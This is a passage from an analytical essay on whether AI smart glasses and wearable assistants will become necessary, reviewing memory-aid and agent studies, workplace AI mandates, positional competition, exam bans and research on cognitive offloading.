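The summaries helped, and the improvement across all 12 people was statistically significant. But the note-takers did better before they saw a summary than the others did afterward, which suggests that an AI summary mostly replaces notes people could have taken themselves. The evidence is weak, because each group had only about four people and no single group's gain was significant. Typing notes is also easier during a speech than in a conversation, where the other person expects a reply.

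The summaries were more useful after three or four days. By then participants remembered only 17.5% of the content without help, and a one- or two-sentence summary added 14 percentage points. Only 22% could recall the name of one speaker, Sarah, which the glasses had stored. The researchers left one of the four speakers out of this round because the glasses had not produced an adequate summary of her talk.

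All of this is evidence for Benefit, but it is much weaker evidence for Worn form, because participants read the summaries as text and never had to recognize a face with a name displayed beside it. A phone could also have made the recordings. The microphone in these glasses is designed to pick out the wearer's voice and suppress everyone else's, which is the opposite of what a memory aid needs, so El Haddad and colleagues suggest recording on a smartphone until someone fixes this.

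A wearable can summarize an experience for its owner, or it can supply cues that help the owner remember it. *Augmenting Personalized Memory via Practical Multimodal Wearable* reports two studies, with 15 and 25 people, of a device called Memento that selects visual cues from a journey. People who saw the cues recalled their route about 20% to 23% better than people who saw none. Such a device fits Fasoli's idea of a complementary artifact, since the user still does the mental work. The comparison doesn't show that the cues had to come from a wearable, because a few phone photos might jog the memory as well.

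Glasses can also record where a person looks. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this to help people with difficult reading. Cameras in the frame track the reader's eyes. Every half second, software marks the point of gaze on a picture of the scene and sends the picture to an AI model, which lists the words the person is looking at. When the reader finishes, the model checks the list for signs of trouble, such as a phrase the reader kept returning to, and a voice assistant uses the results to offer explanations.

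Thirty-six people read one passage with an assistant that knew the text and where they had looked, and another with an assistant that knew only the text. They then answered questions on three plain facts from each passage. With the gaze data, recall rose from 88.9% (96 of 108 facts) to 96.3% (104 of 108). The improvement is probably real, but it couldn't have been much bigger because people already got nearly everything right without the gaze data.

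Readers' understanding did not clearly improve. On questions that asked them to apply the ideas to new situations, the average rose from 49.1% to 51.9%, but the margin of error for that change runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 16. Scores for defining terms rose by 5.6 points, also too little to distinguish from chance. Danry and colleagues suggest that the assistant was good at locating a troublesome word or sentence but did not make readers do the kind of thinking that changes how they understand a subject.

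Their participants wore the same glasses in both conditions, so the gain came from the gaze data, not from wearing an assistant. The study also had no unaided group. For someone reading at a desk, a screen-mounted eye tracker could presumably supply much the same information.

The most encouraging result comes from a test of CrossSense, AI smart glasses for people with dementia. Twenty-three pairs took part, each made up of a person with dementia and a carer. The participants with dementia correctly named 46% of household items without the glasses and 82% with them. An hour after taking the glasses off, they still named 78%.

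After taking the glasses off, people kept 32 of the 36 percentage points they had gained. If the glasses had only been supplying the answers, the score should have dropped back toward 46%. Perhaps the prompts helped people recall names they still knew but struggled to retrieve, or perhaps people relearned the names by hearing them. Either way, in Krakauer's terms, the glasses worked more like an abacus than a calculator, at least for an hour.

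But an hour is short, and if people saw the same kettle each time, some of the improvement could have come from ordinary practice. A fair test would give a second group the same practice, with a carer supplying the names instead of the glasses, and test both groups again after a month. If the carer's group did just as well, the benefit would come from the prompts rather than the glasses. A lasting gain would still be worth looking for, because it would mean that using the device had improved people's performance without it, which is the opposite of what critics of AI glasses fear.

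### Agents, exams and who gets the credit

Researchers have also tried giving the wearer an AI agent. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects Ray-Ban Meta glasses to two AI systems. Google's Gemini Live receives sound and about one image a second from the glasses, and talks with the wearer. It passes tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a web browser, write email and edit files. For example, a wearer can hold up a product, ask for reviews and have the agent add it to an online shopping cart.

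Twelve people did four tasks: turning a printed receipt into a note, drafting an email to a printed paper's author, looking up a book's rating and adding the book to a cart if the rating was high enough, and controlling a smart light bulb. They used the full system, the glasses and Gemini without an agent, and the agent on a phone without camera input. Liu and colleagues report that the full system was 13% to 37% faster than the alternatives, but the statistically significant gains were over the glasses without an agent, on the email and bulb tasks. The phone agent also beat those glasses on the bulb task, and its speed did not differ significantly from the full system's. Most of the time saved seems to have come from letting software do the task, whether on the glasses or the phone.

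Speed also came with mistakes. The full system completed the receipt task correctly only 58% of the time, largely because it misread small print. Across all four tasks, participants succeeded most often when they had no agent and finished the tasks themselves, at 98% compared with 85% for the full system. With so few participants, that gap could be chance, but it fits one participant's comment that with the agents "you will always have to double check".

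Four of the researchers then wore VisionClaw in their daily lives, for 555 interactions. They sorted email while brushing their teeth, saved conference posters by looking at them and asked what a queue on a San Francisco pier was for. These are plausible uses, but the researchers were testing their own invention and were probably less critical of it than other users would be. The camera was involved in 39% of the interactions. For most of the others, earbuds connected to the same agent would presumably have been enough.

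In a much more dramatic result, glasses running GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 92.5 on an exam at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where the class averaged 72. The score is impressive for GPT-5.2 but shows little about the wearer, who has little to do except copy once a camera can read the questions and a model can answer them. A student wearing the glasses should get about 92.5 whether or not they had studied. The size of the gain is also unknown, because the class average doesn't show what the wearer would have scored alone.

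A little arithmetic separates the contribution of the AI from that of the glasses. Let *N* be a person's score with no help, *T* the score with the AI on a telephone and *W* the score with the same AI worn on the face. Then

*W* − *N* = (*T* − *N*) + (*W* − *T*).

When AI glasses improve a student's score, the gain may come from the AI or from wearing it. If a student who would score 72 unaided gets 92.5 with the glasses, and would also get 92.5 by photographing the paper with her phone, the whole 20.5-point gain comes from the AI and the glasses add nothing. Their only advantage in an exam hall is that an invigilator is less likely to notice them, which gives universities a reason to ban them but doesn't improve anyone's thinking.

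### The same job on a phone

*Gaze Archive* (Ren and Lu, 2025) came closest to measuring what wearing the device adds, by testing glasses against a phone. The glasses contain a camera and an eye tracker. To save something, such as the opening time on a sign, the wearer looks at it and taps twice on a ring. The software selects the area around her point of gaze, about as wide as the area the eye sees sharply, and enlarges it to include all of any object it would otherwise cut off. An AI model then describes that area in detail and the background briefly, and stores the descriptions with the time and place. Later she can ask about the sign in ordinary words.

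Sixteen people used the system in a laboratory. A large screen showed a picture and a question indicating which detail to record, and they had to follow a spoken clip of about 20 seconds while recording it. They used the glasses for half of the trials. For the rest, they had to pick up a phone from a nearby table, open the camera, frame the shot and take it. Recording took an average of 2.38 seconds with the glasses and 7.57 seconds with the phone.

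The glasses didn't produce better records than the phone. When asked about the details afterward, the AI model scored 0.66 out of 1 using the glasses' pictures and 0.73 using the phone's, a difference that could easily be chance. The phone's camera captured about ten times as many pixels, which probably helped. These scores measure the model's performance, and nobody tested what the participants themselves could remember.

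On this evidence, wearing the glasses saves about five seconds and some effort, and all 16 participants preferred them. The delay matters little for a sign that will still be there tomorrow, but it could mean missing a detail on the side of a passing van. The experiment may understate the advantage because participants followed on-screen instructions about when to start recording. In real life, many people would decide that getting the phone out wasn't worth the trouble.

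This suggests that worn AI ought to help when events pass quickly, when the wearer's hands are busy, and during conversation. A mechanic holding a part in place can't type a question about it. In conversation, people notice when someone looks down at a screen, and the wearer may need a name within a second or two. Memoro was built for use in conversation, although it needed only a headset. A camera close to the eyes helps when the question is about what the wearer is looking at. Three of Ren and Lu's participants spent ten minutes in a bookshop, and the AI answered questions about what they had wanted to record. It scored 0.85 with pictures from the glasses and 0.63 with pictures from a chest camera, which often pointed the wrong way.

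There is little reason to expect the same at a desk. Someone writing a report or checking a budget already has a computer with a large screen, a keyboard, the documents and direct access to the AI. Glasses would add a camera pointing at the screen and, on some models, a smaller display. Much of the office work that Zuckerberg's audience of analysts does happens at a desk, as presumably does much of the competition he had in mind.

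*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory aid for conversation that runs on an ordinary phone or in a web browser. It records speech with consent, picks out tasks, names, appointments and the places where people have put things, and answers questions about them later. The team chose the phone because many people with memory loss can't easily get hold of a wearable or won't tolerate one.

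### Delay, interruption and battery life

A correct prompt can still arrive too late. The gaze-aware assistant took an average of 4.1 seconds to get from an observation to an available answer. VisionClaw's median delay in daily use was 12.2 seconds, and even spoken exchanges that required no action took 8.4 seconds. A 12-second delay is fine for adding milk to a shopping list, but a name that arrives 12 seconds after a handshake is not much help. Liu and colleagues found that waiting bothered them less than it would have on a phone because they could carry on with what they were doing. Without a screen, however, they often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed.

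The evidence on distraction is mixed. In Ren and Lu's experiment, participants correctly answered 84% of the questions about the spoken clip when they recorded with the glasses and 78% when they used the phone, but the difference was not significant. Yet they rated the phone far more disruptive, at 4.13 on a five-point scale compared with 1.81 for the glasses. They may have felt interrupted without missing much of what they heard. The experiment also had participants sit in front of a screen for 20 seconds, which is less demanding than crossing a road while a voice reads out an email.

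Unrequested prompts are more troublesome. Danry and colleagues' assistant at first interrupted people while they were reading. The interruptions came at bad moments and frustrated readers, even when the assistant was right about what they hadn't understood, so the researchers made it wait until the end of the passage. It also misinterpreted readers' gaze fairly often. Several readers had reread a sentence to check it or to connect two ideas, and the assistant took this for confusion. One complained that the passages it flagged "were the parts I understood the best".

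*MemoProAgent* (2026) tests whether a model that watches video from the wearer's point of view can give a useful reminder without being asked. A leading model succeeded 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the right memory at the right moment, 38% when they withheld the timing, and 15% when they withheld the memory. The model could write a good reminder when given both, but it had trouble finding the relevant fact in what it had stored and recognizing when to bring it up.

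Timing is easier when the task has a known order. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes glasses that guide people through jobs such as making tea or assembling a computer. The system has the steps in advance, tracks head and hand movements to estimate the wearer's progress, and shows the next instruction as the current step is ending. It judged correctly whether to prompt in 86.9% of 1,089 examples, with missed prompts and unnecessary ones each below 8%. In a separate trial, 20 people used it, mostly to make snacks, and 90% found it useful. These figures don't measure whether people cooked faster or made fewer mistakes.

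An error rate of a few percent can also be worse than it sounds. Suppose glasses decide once a minute whether to speak, and 5% of these decisions lead to an unnecessary prompt. The wearer would get 48 pointless interruptions over sixteen waking hours. A device that people wear all day would need a far lower error rate, because it should usually stay silent when they aren't following a recipe.

Wrong content is harder for the wearer to catch than bad timing. El Haddad's participants complained most often about the quality of the summaries, some of which contained false information. Jawaid and colleagues try to address this by having their assistant cite the conversation and time behind each answer, and decline to answer when it finds no record. Users can then check an answer against its source, though checking takes time that the assistant was supposed to save.

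Battery life limits all of these uses. Liu and colleagues added an audio-only mode to VisionClaw because continuous video drained the glasses and strained the connection. Although they call the system "always-on", the four researchers interacted with it for 25.8 hours over 55 person-days, or about 28 minutes per person per day of use. Ren and Lu avoid the problem by recording only when the wearer taps the ring. During the bookshop visits, their glasses stored about 5 megabytes, while the chest camera, which ran continuously, stored more than 1,000.

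However, recording only on request brings back the problem of the forgotten deadline, because the wearer has to know at the time that something will matter. One VisionClaw user realized partway through a casual chat that it was worth keeping and asked the system to save it. This worked only because the microphone had been on from the start.

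## When a useful tool becomes a necessary one

Glasses that save their wearer a few seconds when she photographs a sign are useful, but she can manage without them. Zuckerberg is right only if something turns that convenience into a need. He suggested that rivalry could do this when he spoke of the people someone works with or competes against. People also come to need tools for other reasons, and each reason requires different evidence.

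### Four ways to need a tool

| Why someone needs the tool | Example | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible without it | A phone, for talking to a sister in another city | Another tool that does the same task |
| Rivals who have it win | A calculator, in a timed test that allows one | A test that rewards something else |
| People have rebuilt the surroundings around it | A car, in a suburb with no shops or buses | Shops and buses |
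| An institution requires it | A smartphone, for a bank that approves payments only through its app | A change in the bank's rules |

The reasons for using a tool can change over time. A calculator was once just an advantage in tests that allowed one. Then examiners stopped choosing numbers that work out neatly and schools stopped teaching pupils to use tables of logarithms, so a pupil without a calculator could no longer finish the test. Today the AP Calculus exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, requires a graphing calculator for some questions.

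Usefulness is weaker than any of these. A calculator is useful for splitting a restaurant bill, but four friends can work it out on a napkin. Habit is also different from need, though the two can look alike. Someone who always drives to a shop 300 yards away will walk there while her car is being repaired, and after a week she may not mind.

Dependence on a tool comes from the user's own history. A shopkeeper who can no longer add up a column of figures after twenty years with a calculator depends on it, while a colleague who never used one can still do the sums. A tool is necessary when the task or the surroundings require it. In a suburb without buses, someone who has never owned a car is as stranded as someone whose car has broken down. So one way to check whether people need a tool is to look at those who never had it. If they are doing fine, the task and the surroundings don't require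 it, though its users may be attached to it or may have lost a skill.

Few tasks require AI glasses, because a phone can usually do the same job. But Zuckerberg's comparison with smartphones suggests that he expects society to adapt to the glasses, as well as wearers to gain an advantage over people without them.

### Radical monopoly

In *Energy and Equity*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) used the term "radical monopoly" for what happens when a society rebuilds itself around a tool. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the supply of a product. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale, people would have less choice, but they could still drink water. In a radical monopoly, one type of product takes over a need and drives out the ways people used to meet it themselves. Cars can have a radical monopoly over getting to work even when dozens of car makers compete.

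A useful tool becomes necessary gradually. With cars, the first drivers can reach a cheaper shop on the edge of town. Once enough of their neighbors drive, shops and employers move out to where land is cheap, and the bus company loses passengers and cuts its routes. Someone who still walks can go as far as ever but can reach fewer shops and jobs than before. People now need cars partly because the spread of driving has lengthened the journeys that cars at first shortened.

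Illich estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and traveled 7,500 miles. That comes to less than five miles an hour, a little faster than walking. The calculation is unfair to cars because it leaves out benefits such as reaching a hospital in twenty minutes or having the garden that drew many people to the suburbs. But it shows why the benefit of a tool is hard to judge once everyone has it. A car looks indispensable when you compare a driver with a pedestrian in a modern suburb, but part of the driver's advantage exists only because other people drive.

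Smartphones have already become necessary in the same way for some tasks, such as paying for parking where there is no meter, only a sign with a code to scan. The same could happen with AI glasses. A museum could take down its labels because visitors' glasses describe the paintings, or an office could stop taking minutes because everyone's assistant keeps its own record. A new colleague without an assistant would then have no record to check for what a meeting decided, even if her memory were as good as her predecessor's.

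In both of these cases, a phone would be enough. Illich's idea of radical monopoly is about types of product, and the type most likely to gain one is the AI assistant, whatever device people use it on. Glasses would gain one only if someone designed a service that works only for people whose hands are free and whose camera is already pointing the right way. A warehouse might design such a service, but a tax office has little reason to.

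### When only rank pays

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described how competition can make people work harder for no gain. Some goods are positional, meaning their value to one person depends on how much other people have. Hirsch's best-known illustration is a crowd in which one person stands on tiptoe to see better. If everyone does it, nobody sees better. He thought education worked partly this way, because employers ask for higher qualifications as more people get them.

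A small example shows how this could apply to a device. Suppose Dana and Lee do the same job, and each scores 60 on their employer's measure without the device and 70 with it. The employer pays a yearly bonus of $1,000 to whoever scores higher and splits it if they tie. The device costs $100 a year. Dana's bonus, minus the cost of any device she buys, is:

| | Lee goes without | Lee has the device |
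|---|---|---|
| Dana goes without | $500 | $0 |
| Dana has the device | $900 | $400 |

Dana is better off buying the device whatever Lee does, and the same is true for Lee. So both buy it, both score 70, and they tie as they did before. Each ends up with $400 instead of the $500 they would have had if neither had bought one. If only Dana gave hers up, she would get nothing, so she now needs the device even though it has not moved her ahead of Lee.

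Their employer may still have gained, because the two of them now produce 140 points instead of 120. If each point represents a repaired engine, customers are better off too. If the scores only decide who gets a place, as in an entrance exam, only the company that makes the device has gained.

Now suppose the employer drops the bonus and pays $20 a point. The device is then useful to both Dana and Lee, but neither needs it. Dana earns $1,200 without it and $1,400 with it, or $1,300 after paying for it, so she gains $100 whatever Lee does. If Lee doesn't like wearing it, he can refuse and still earn his $1,200, because Dana's purchase doesn't reduce his pay.

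At $250, the device is a bad buy for someone who earns $20 a point, because ten extra points bring in only $200. Under the bonus scheme, both would still buy it, as they would at any price below $500. People who compete for rank can therefore all end up with a device that none of them would have bought for the extra output alone, which is another reason sales are weak evidence for the Competition premise.

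Most real jobs reward both output and rank, because people earn a wage for what they do and win promotion by doing it better than others. An employer who pays for output may also raise the target to 70 points once most of the staff reach it, and Lee's job is then at risk if he still scores the 60 that was adequate last year.

Writers on the ethics of enhancement have worried about this kind of pressure for decades. In *The Coercive Power of Drugs in Sports* (1983), the bioethicist Thomas Murray argued that athletes who don't want to take drugs lose much of their freedom to refuse once their rivals take them. Nobody orders them to, but they have to take the drugs, accept a disadvantage or leave the sport they have trained for since childhood. Later writers argued that people face the same pressure to take pills that improve concentration once employers or schools expect the results. They call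 it indirect or implicit coercion.

"Coercion" may be too strong a word. A runner who trains twice a day also puts pressure on her rivals, but few people think she coerces them. Murray's case is persuasive because the drugs are dangerous and the athletes' gains largely cancel out. When a tool is harmless and the extra output is worth having, competition to use it is just how better methods spread. AI glasses are somewhere in between. They are much safer than steroids, but a worker who feels obliged to wear a microphone and a camera all day gives up some privacy, and so do her colleagues.

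### What happened at work

Some employers have already made AI necessary by requiring it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Some workplaces make employees log a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens (the small units of text by which companies meter AI), according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

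A worker in such a workplace needs AI to keep her job, whether or not it helps her do it. Employees may not know about the requirement. Dobson (2026) reports in *'It basically underlies everything we do in HR'* that half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical roles never formally told their staff. The cybersecurity company Mimecast has a more sensible policy than counting tokens. According to Stoller (2026) in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, it grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved.

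Outside these companies, many people still work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the polling company Gallup, shows that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and only 16% used it daily. Use is rising quickly, from 45% and 10% a year earlier, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. It also varies widely by industry, and working without AI is now unusual for a programmer but probably not for a nurse. Daily use is 44% among technology workers, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in seven other industries.

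Even people who use AI spend most of their working time on other things. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a national survey from May 2026 in which 45.2% of workers used AI for their jobs. AI accounted for 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them, or about 53 minutes per 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. Among employees whose organizations have introduced AI, Gallup found that 65% thought it had improved their productivity, but 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization works. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort.

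Employers' expectations seem to rise with AI use. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 US workers that summer for *AI and Time at Work*. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. This is consistent with employers moving the target from 60 to 70, but demanding employers may also push their staff to use AI. The exact figures deserve some caution because the sample came from an online panel that wasn't randomly chosen.

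None of these surveys measures whether people without AI fall behind. Comparing AI users with everyone else won't show this either, because the users were already more likely to have good jobs, as Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*. The best evidence comes from programmers, whose work leaves detailed records.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the developers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The developers reached the target in the tenth month, and by April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

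AI probably accounts for only part of that rise. To separate its effect from other changes at the company, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave much smaller increases, roughly 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

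The most interesting finding for the Competition premise is that the top quarter of developers by AI use roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. If the company had promoted people by the number of pull requests, someone who barely used AI would have been at a disadvantage. But the developers chose how much to use it, and the keenest may have pulled ahead for other reasons too.

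More pull requests also don't necessarily mean a better product, and the researchers say their data don't show what the extra code was worth. The added changes were larger than the old ones, and developers didn't have to undo more of them, so the increase wasn't just trivial or faulty work. But reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers approved more of them without comment.

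Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from writing code to releasing software and its use by customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, commits (saved changes to the code) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

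Their explanation is that people still have to do the later steps. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and the other half checking and launching it. If AI made the writing instantaneous, the team could at most double its output, because checking and launching would take as long as before. The data fit a model in which extra code from AI can replace very little of the human effort in the later steps. So a developer without AI falls far behind in commits, less far in releases, and perhaps hardly at all in making software that people use. How much she needs AI depends on which of these her employer rewards.

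These two studies give Competition real support for AI in programming, probably the field where AI has changed work the most, but they don't support it for glasses. The developers used AI through ordinary computers, and there is no comparable study of a workforce in which some people used AI on a wearable device and others used it on a screen.

### Better and worse assistants

Dana and Lee tied because the device helped them equally. If Lee can afford a better model that takes him to 75, he wins the bonus every year that Dana can't match him. Giving everyone an assistant therefore doesn't end the competition, because people can still compete over who has the best one.

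Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe three ways access to AI agents can be unequal. Some people have no agent they can use, because of its price, their language or where they live. Some have one that reasons less well or can't connect to important services. And some have only one, while a large company runs thousands. Sharp and colleagues argue that this inequality goes beyond older gaps in access to technology, because a person with many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a good tool, and because agents can compete directly with one another.

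When two people leave the haggling over a used car to AI agents, the buyer's skill at judging cars counts for little if the seller's agent bargains better than hers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents lose out in such deals. Proposed remedies include a basic agent for everyone and credentials that would match agents only with others of similar ability. The paper adds that agents could help ordinary people against online platforms that now have great power over them.

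The gains from AI at work are already uneven. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 59% of workers with a graduate degree said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those who had only finished high school. Half of the hours saved went to 8% of workers. Much of this difference comes from the jobs people do, because a lawyer has more text to give an AI than a cook does. Training seems to matter too. Among AI users, 83% of those whose employer had trained them saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of other users, though employers may train the people most likely to benefit.

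Cost could widen the gap. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average monthly spending per developer on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. A large employer can pay that, but many freelancers can't. But Sharp and colleagues note that prices for a given level of AI have been falling, that people can now give instructions in plain language, and that in several earlier studies AI helped less experienced workers most. A cheap assistant may be good enough for most purposes. If so, owning the best one would matter mainly when people compete directly.

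Sharp and colleagues also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, either provided by the state or subsidized. This would help people who are falling behind now, but it could also make agents harder to refuse. Once every citizen has one, a government office can more easily justify closing its counter. Sharp and colleagues warn that people without agents could be at a disadvantage if public services are designed around them.

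### When AI works alone

All of this assumes that a person with AI does better than the AI by itself. If the AI does the job just as well alone, an employer has no reason to prefer an applicant who wears the glasses.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors who had GPT-4 evidently didn't follow it when it was right.

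Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found something similar. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped when the person was stronger, but adding a person to a stronger AI tended to make the results worse. Both studies used AI much weaker than today's models, so the person is now the weaker partner on more tasks.

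Programming has moved in the same direction. By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company were labeled as AI-written, and AI reviewed more of them than people did. Yet output per developer was still rising, and the company still had hundreds of developers. Demirer and colleagues would say this is because people remain the bottleneck, and a worker who relieves a bottleneck is valuable. That explanation holds only until AI can do the checking and launching too.

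The case for glasses is stronger for physical work. A nurse changing a dressing or a mechanic under a car does something an AI model can't, and glasses let the AI see what their hands are doing. Robots may eventually change that, but for now these workers have the most to gain from wearing AI. Most of them, however, work in industries where few people use AI every day.

At a desk, people's remaining job is increasingly to decide what the agents should do and to judge the results. People may well compete on how well they do this, as the gap between heavy and light users suggests, but they can do it from a laptop.

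### Bans, backlash and the right to stay offline

People can also decide that a tool should stay optional, and universities are trying to do so in exams. The University of Auckland recently disciplined a student for taking AI glasses into a test after organizers had banned smart devices, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). In Taiwan, an applicant to a leading medical school was caught because the frame of their glasses gave off heat. South Korean examiners caught people wearing smart glasses in English tests on separate occasions in May.

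A ban that works helps both Dana and Lee, because they go back to 60, tie as before, and don't have to buy anything. If the ban doesn't work, anyone who obeys it is worse off than with no ban, because Lee can smuggle his glasses in and take the whole bonus. Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that nobody can reliably detect these devices and that most of the known cases came to light by chance. Earbuds can do the same job. Ulrich Speidel, an Auckland computer scientist, thinks his university is coping for now but that it will be "checkmate" once smart glasses come as contact lenses.

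Corbin advises changing the assessment. He doubts that exams are the best way to find out what students can do, and he doesn't think they justify the policing involved, which includes inspecting people's bodies. A university could, for example, question students in person about work they have done over several weeks. That would make the glasses less useful for cheating, though a student could still wear an earbud.

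Other venues restrict glasses because of the camera. English law has banned photography in court since 1925. In 2013 the 5 Point Cafe, a bar in Seattle, announced that it would not admit customers wearing Google Glass, and the following year American film studios and cinema owners told audiences to put wearable recording devices away. People whose AI glasses have prescription lenses then need a second, ordinary pair to see the film. But such rules also preserve a few places where nobody is at a disadvantage without AI glasses.

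Public disapproval can work in the same way. In July 2026, Bell's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* reported that online criticism was affecting whether owners wore their glasses. Times Higher Education describes similar anger in Australia at men who use "creep glasses" to film women covertly. The anger grew in August, when a department store chain sold out of A$89 smart glasses, and the attorney-general has asked the privacy commissioner to prioritise the matter. In the bonus example, if the embarrassment of wearing the device feels as bad as losing $500, neither Dana nor Lee will use it, even when the bonus depends only on rank.

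This backlash is mostly about cameras, so it may do little to slow the adoption of audio-only glasses or earbuds. A stranger can't easily tell whether someone wearing earbuds is listening to music or to an AI's answers.

Some campaigners want to protect people who use no such device. In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. The canton of Neuchâtel adopted a similar right the next year. In Germany, the digital-rights group Digitalcourage has petitioned for a constitutional guarantee that people can use basic services without going online or installing an app.

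These measures deal with institutions that require a device and with surroundings designed for people who have one. A right to an offline life could make a canton keep accepting paper forms, and a broader law might make a railway keep selling tickets at a counter. Neither would help Dana with her bonus, because Lee could still wear his glasses and outscore her. Their employer would have to ban the device or stop basing bonuses on rank.

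## How people hand memory and thinking to tools

People write shopping lists and set alarms because it is easier than remembering, even when no rival or employer pushes them to. Psychologists have studied how people make that choice and what they forget as a result. The Cost premise depends heavily on this research, because using a memory aid may make people worse at remembering.

### When people trust their own memory

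Cognitive offloading means using an action or an external tool to reduce the mental work a task requires. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the everyday examples of setting a phone to announce an appointment and tilting your head to look at a rotated picture. Tilting your head needs no tool, but it counts because it saves you from rotating the picture mentally. Asking AI glasses when something is due also counts, although the only action is speaking.

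Risko and Gilbert explain how people decide whether to rely on a tool through metacognition, people's awareness of their own mental abilities. Setting a reminder takes effort, which is worthwhile only if people might otherwise forget. They can't know in advance whether they will, so they go by how good they think their memory is. As a result, they set reminders they don't need if they underrate their memory, or go without and forget if they overrate it.

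Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, studies these mistakes with a computer game. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the results. Players drag numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box. Some circles first appear in the color of another side of the box, and players must drag these to the matching side when they reach them in the sequence. A player can try to remember which circles these are, or she can move each one next to the correct side as soon as it appears, much as people leave a parcel by the front door to remind themselves to post it.

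The game pays more for unaided memory. Suppose a player remembers 55% of the special circles on her own and 100% with reminders, and earns 10 points for each one she remembers unaided. Her memory is then worth an average of 5.5 points a circle. If the game offers 5 points a circle with reminders, she should refuse, and if it offers 6, she should accept. More generally, if she remembers a fraction *m* unaided and a fraction *r* with reminders, an offer of *v* points is worth taking when

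*v* > 10 × *m* / *r*.

If she wrongly believes she remembers only 40%, she expects 4 points a circle from her memory, so she accepts the offer of 5 and loses half a point on every circle. A player with the same memory who believes she remembers 70% expects 7 points, so she turns down the offer of 6 and also loses half a point on every circle.

Players usually choose reminders more often than they should. Researchers judge this against each person's break-even point, which they calculate from rounds where the player must use either reminders or memory alone. Players also tend to underestimate how well they would do without reminders. In one experiment, the researchers described similar scores to some players as "excellent work" and to others as leaving "room for improvement". The praise made players more confident and less reliant on reminders, but didn't improve their memory. Because the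 researchers controlled the feedback, this is good evidence that confidence itself affects whether people choose reminders.

Low confidence only partly explains why people overuse reminders. Players given easy practice rounds and praise became overconfident but still used too many reminders. Paying people for performance reduced this overuse but did not eliminate it, which suggests that people also use reminders to avoid mental effort. Habit matters too. People who had to use reminders in the first half of one experiment tended to keep using them when they were free to stop.

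Outside the game, setting too many reminders may be a sensible mistake, because an unnecessary alarm takes a few seconds, while a missed dose of medicine can put someone in hospital. Setting too few is more worrying. In one experiment, adults aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory and did not set enough reminders to make up for its decline. In another, older players chose close to the best number. Children under nine knew that three things were harder to remember than one, but they didn't set reminders more often when they had three to remember.

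The game is artificial, and players have to remember each circle for only a few seconds. But *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* reports experiments with 1,196 participants in which scores on an earlier version weakly predicted who would remember to visit a web page up to a week later. More traditional memory tests predicted this less well.

### What people gain and what they forget

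Reminders work very well while people have them. In one set of experiments that Gilbert and colleagues describe, players forgot about 45% of the special circles they had to remember when they relied on memory, and about 5% when they used reminders. There is also good evidence from everyday life. Fellers (2024), in *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks*, cites a pooled analysis of 12 randomized trials in which text messages reminded patients to take their blood pressure medicine. The messages improved patients' blood pressure, and patients also reported taking their pills more reliably.

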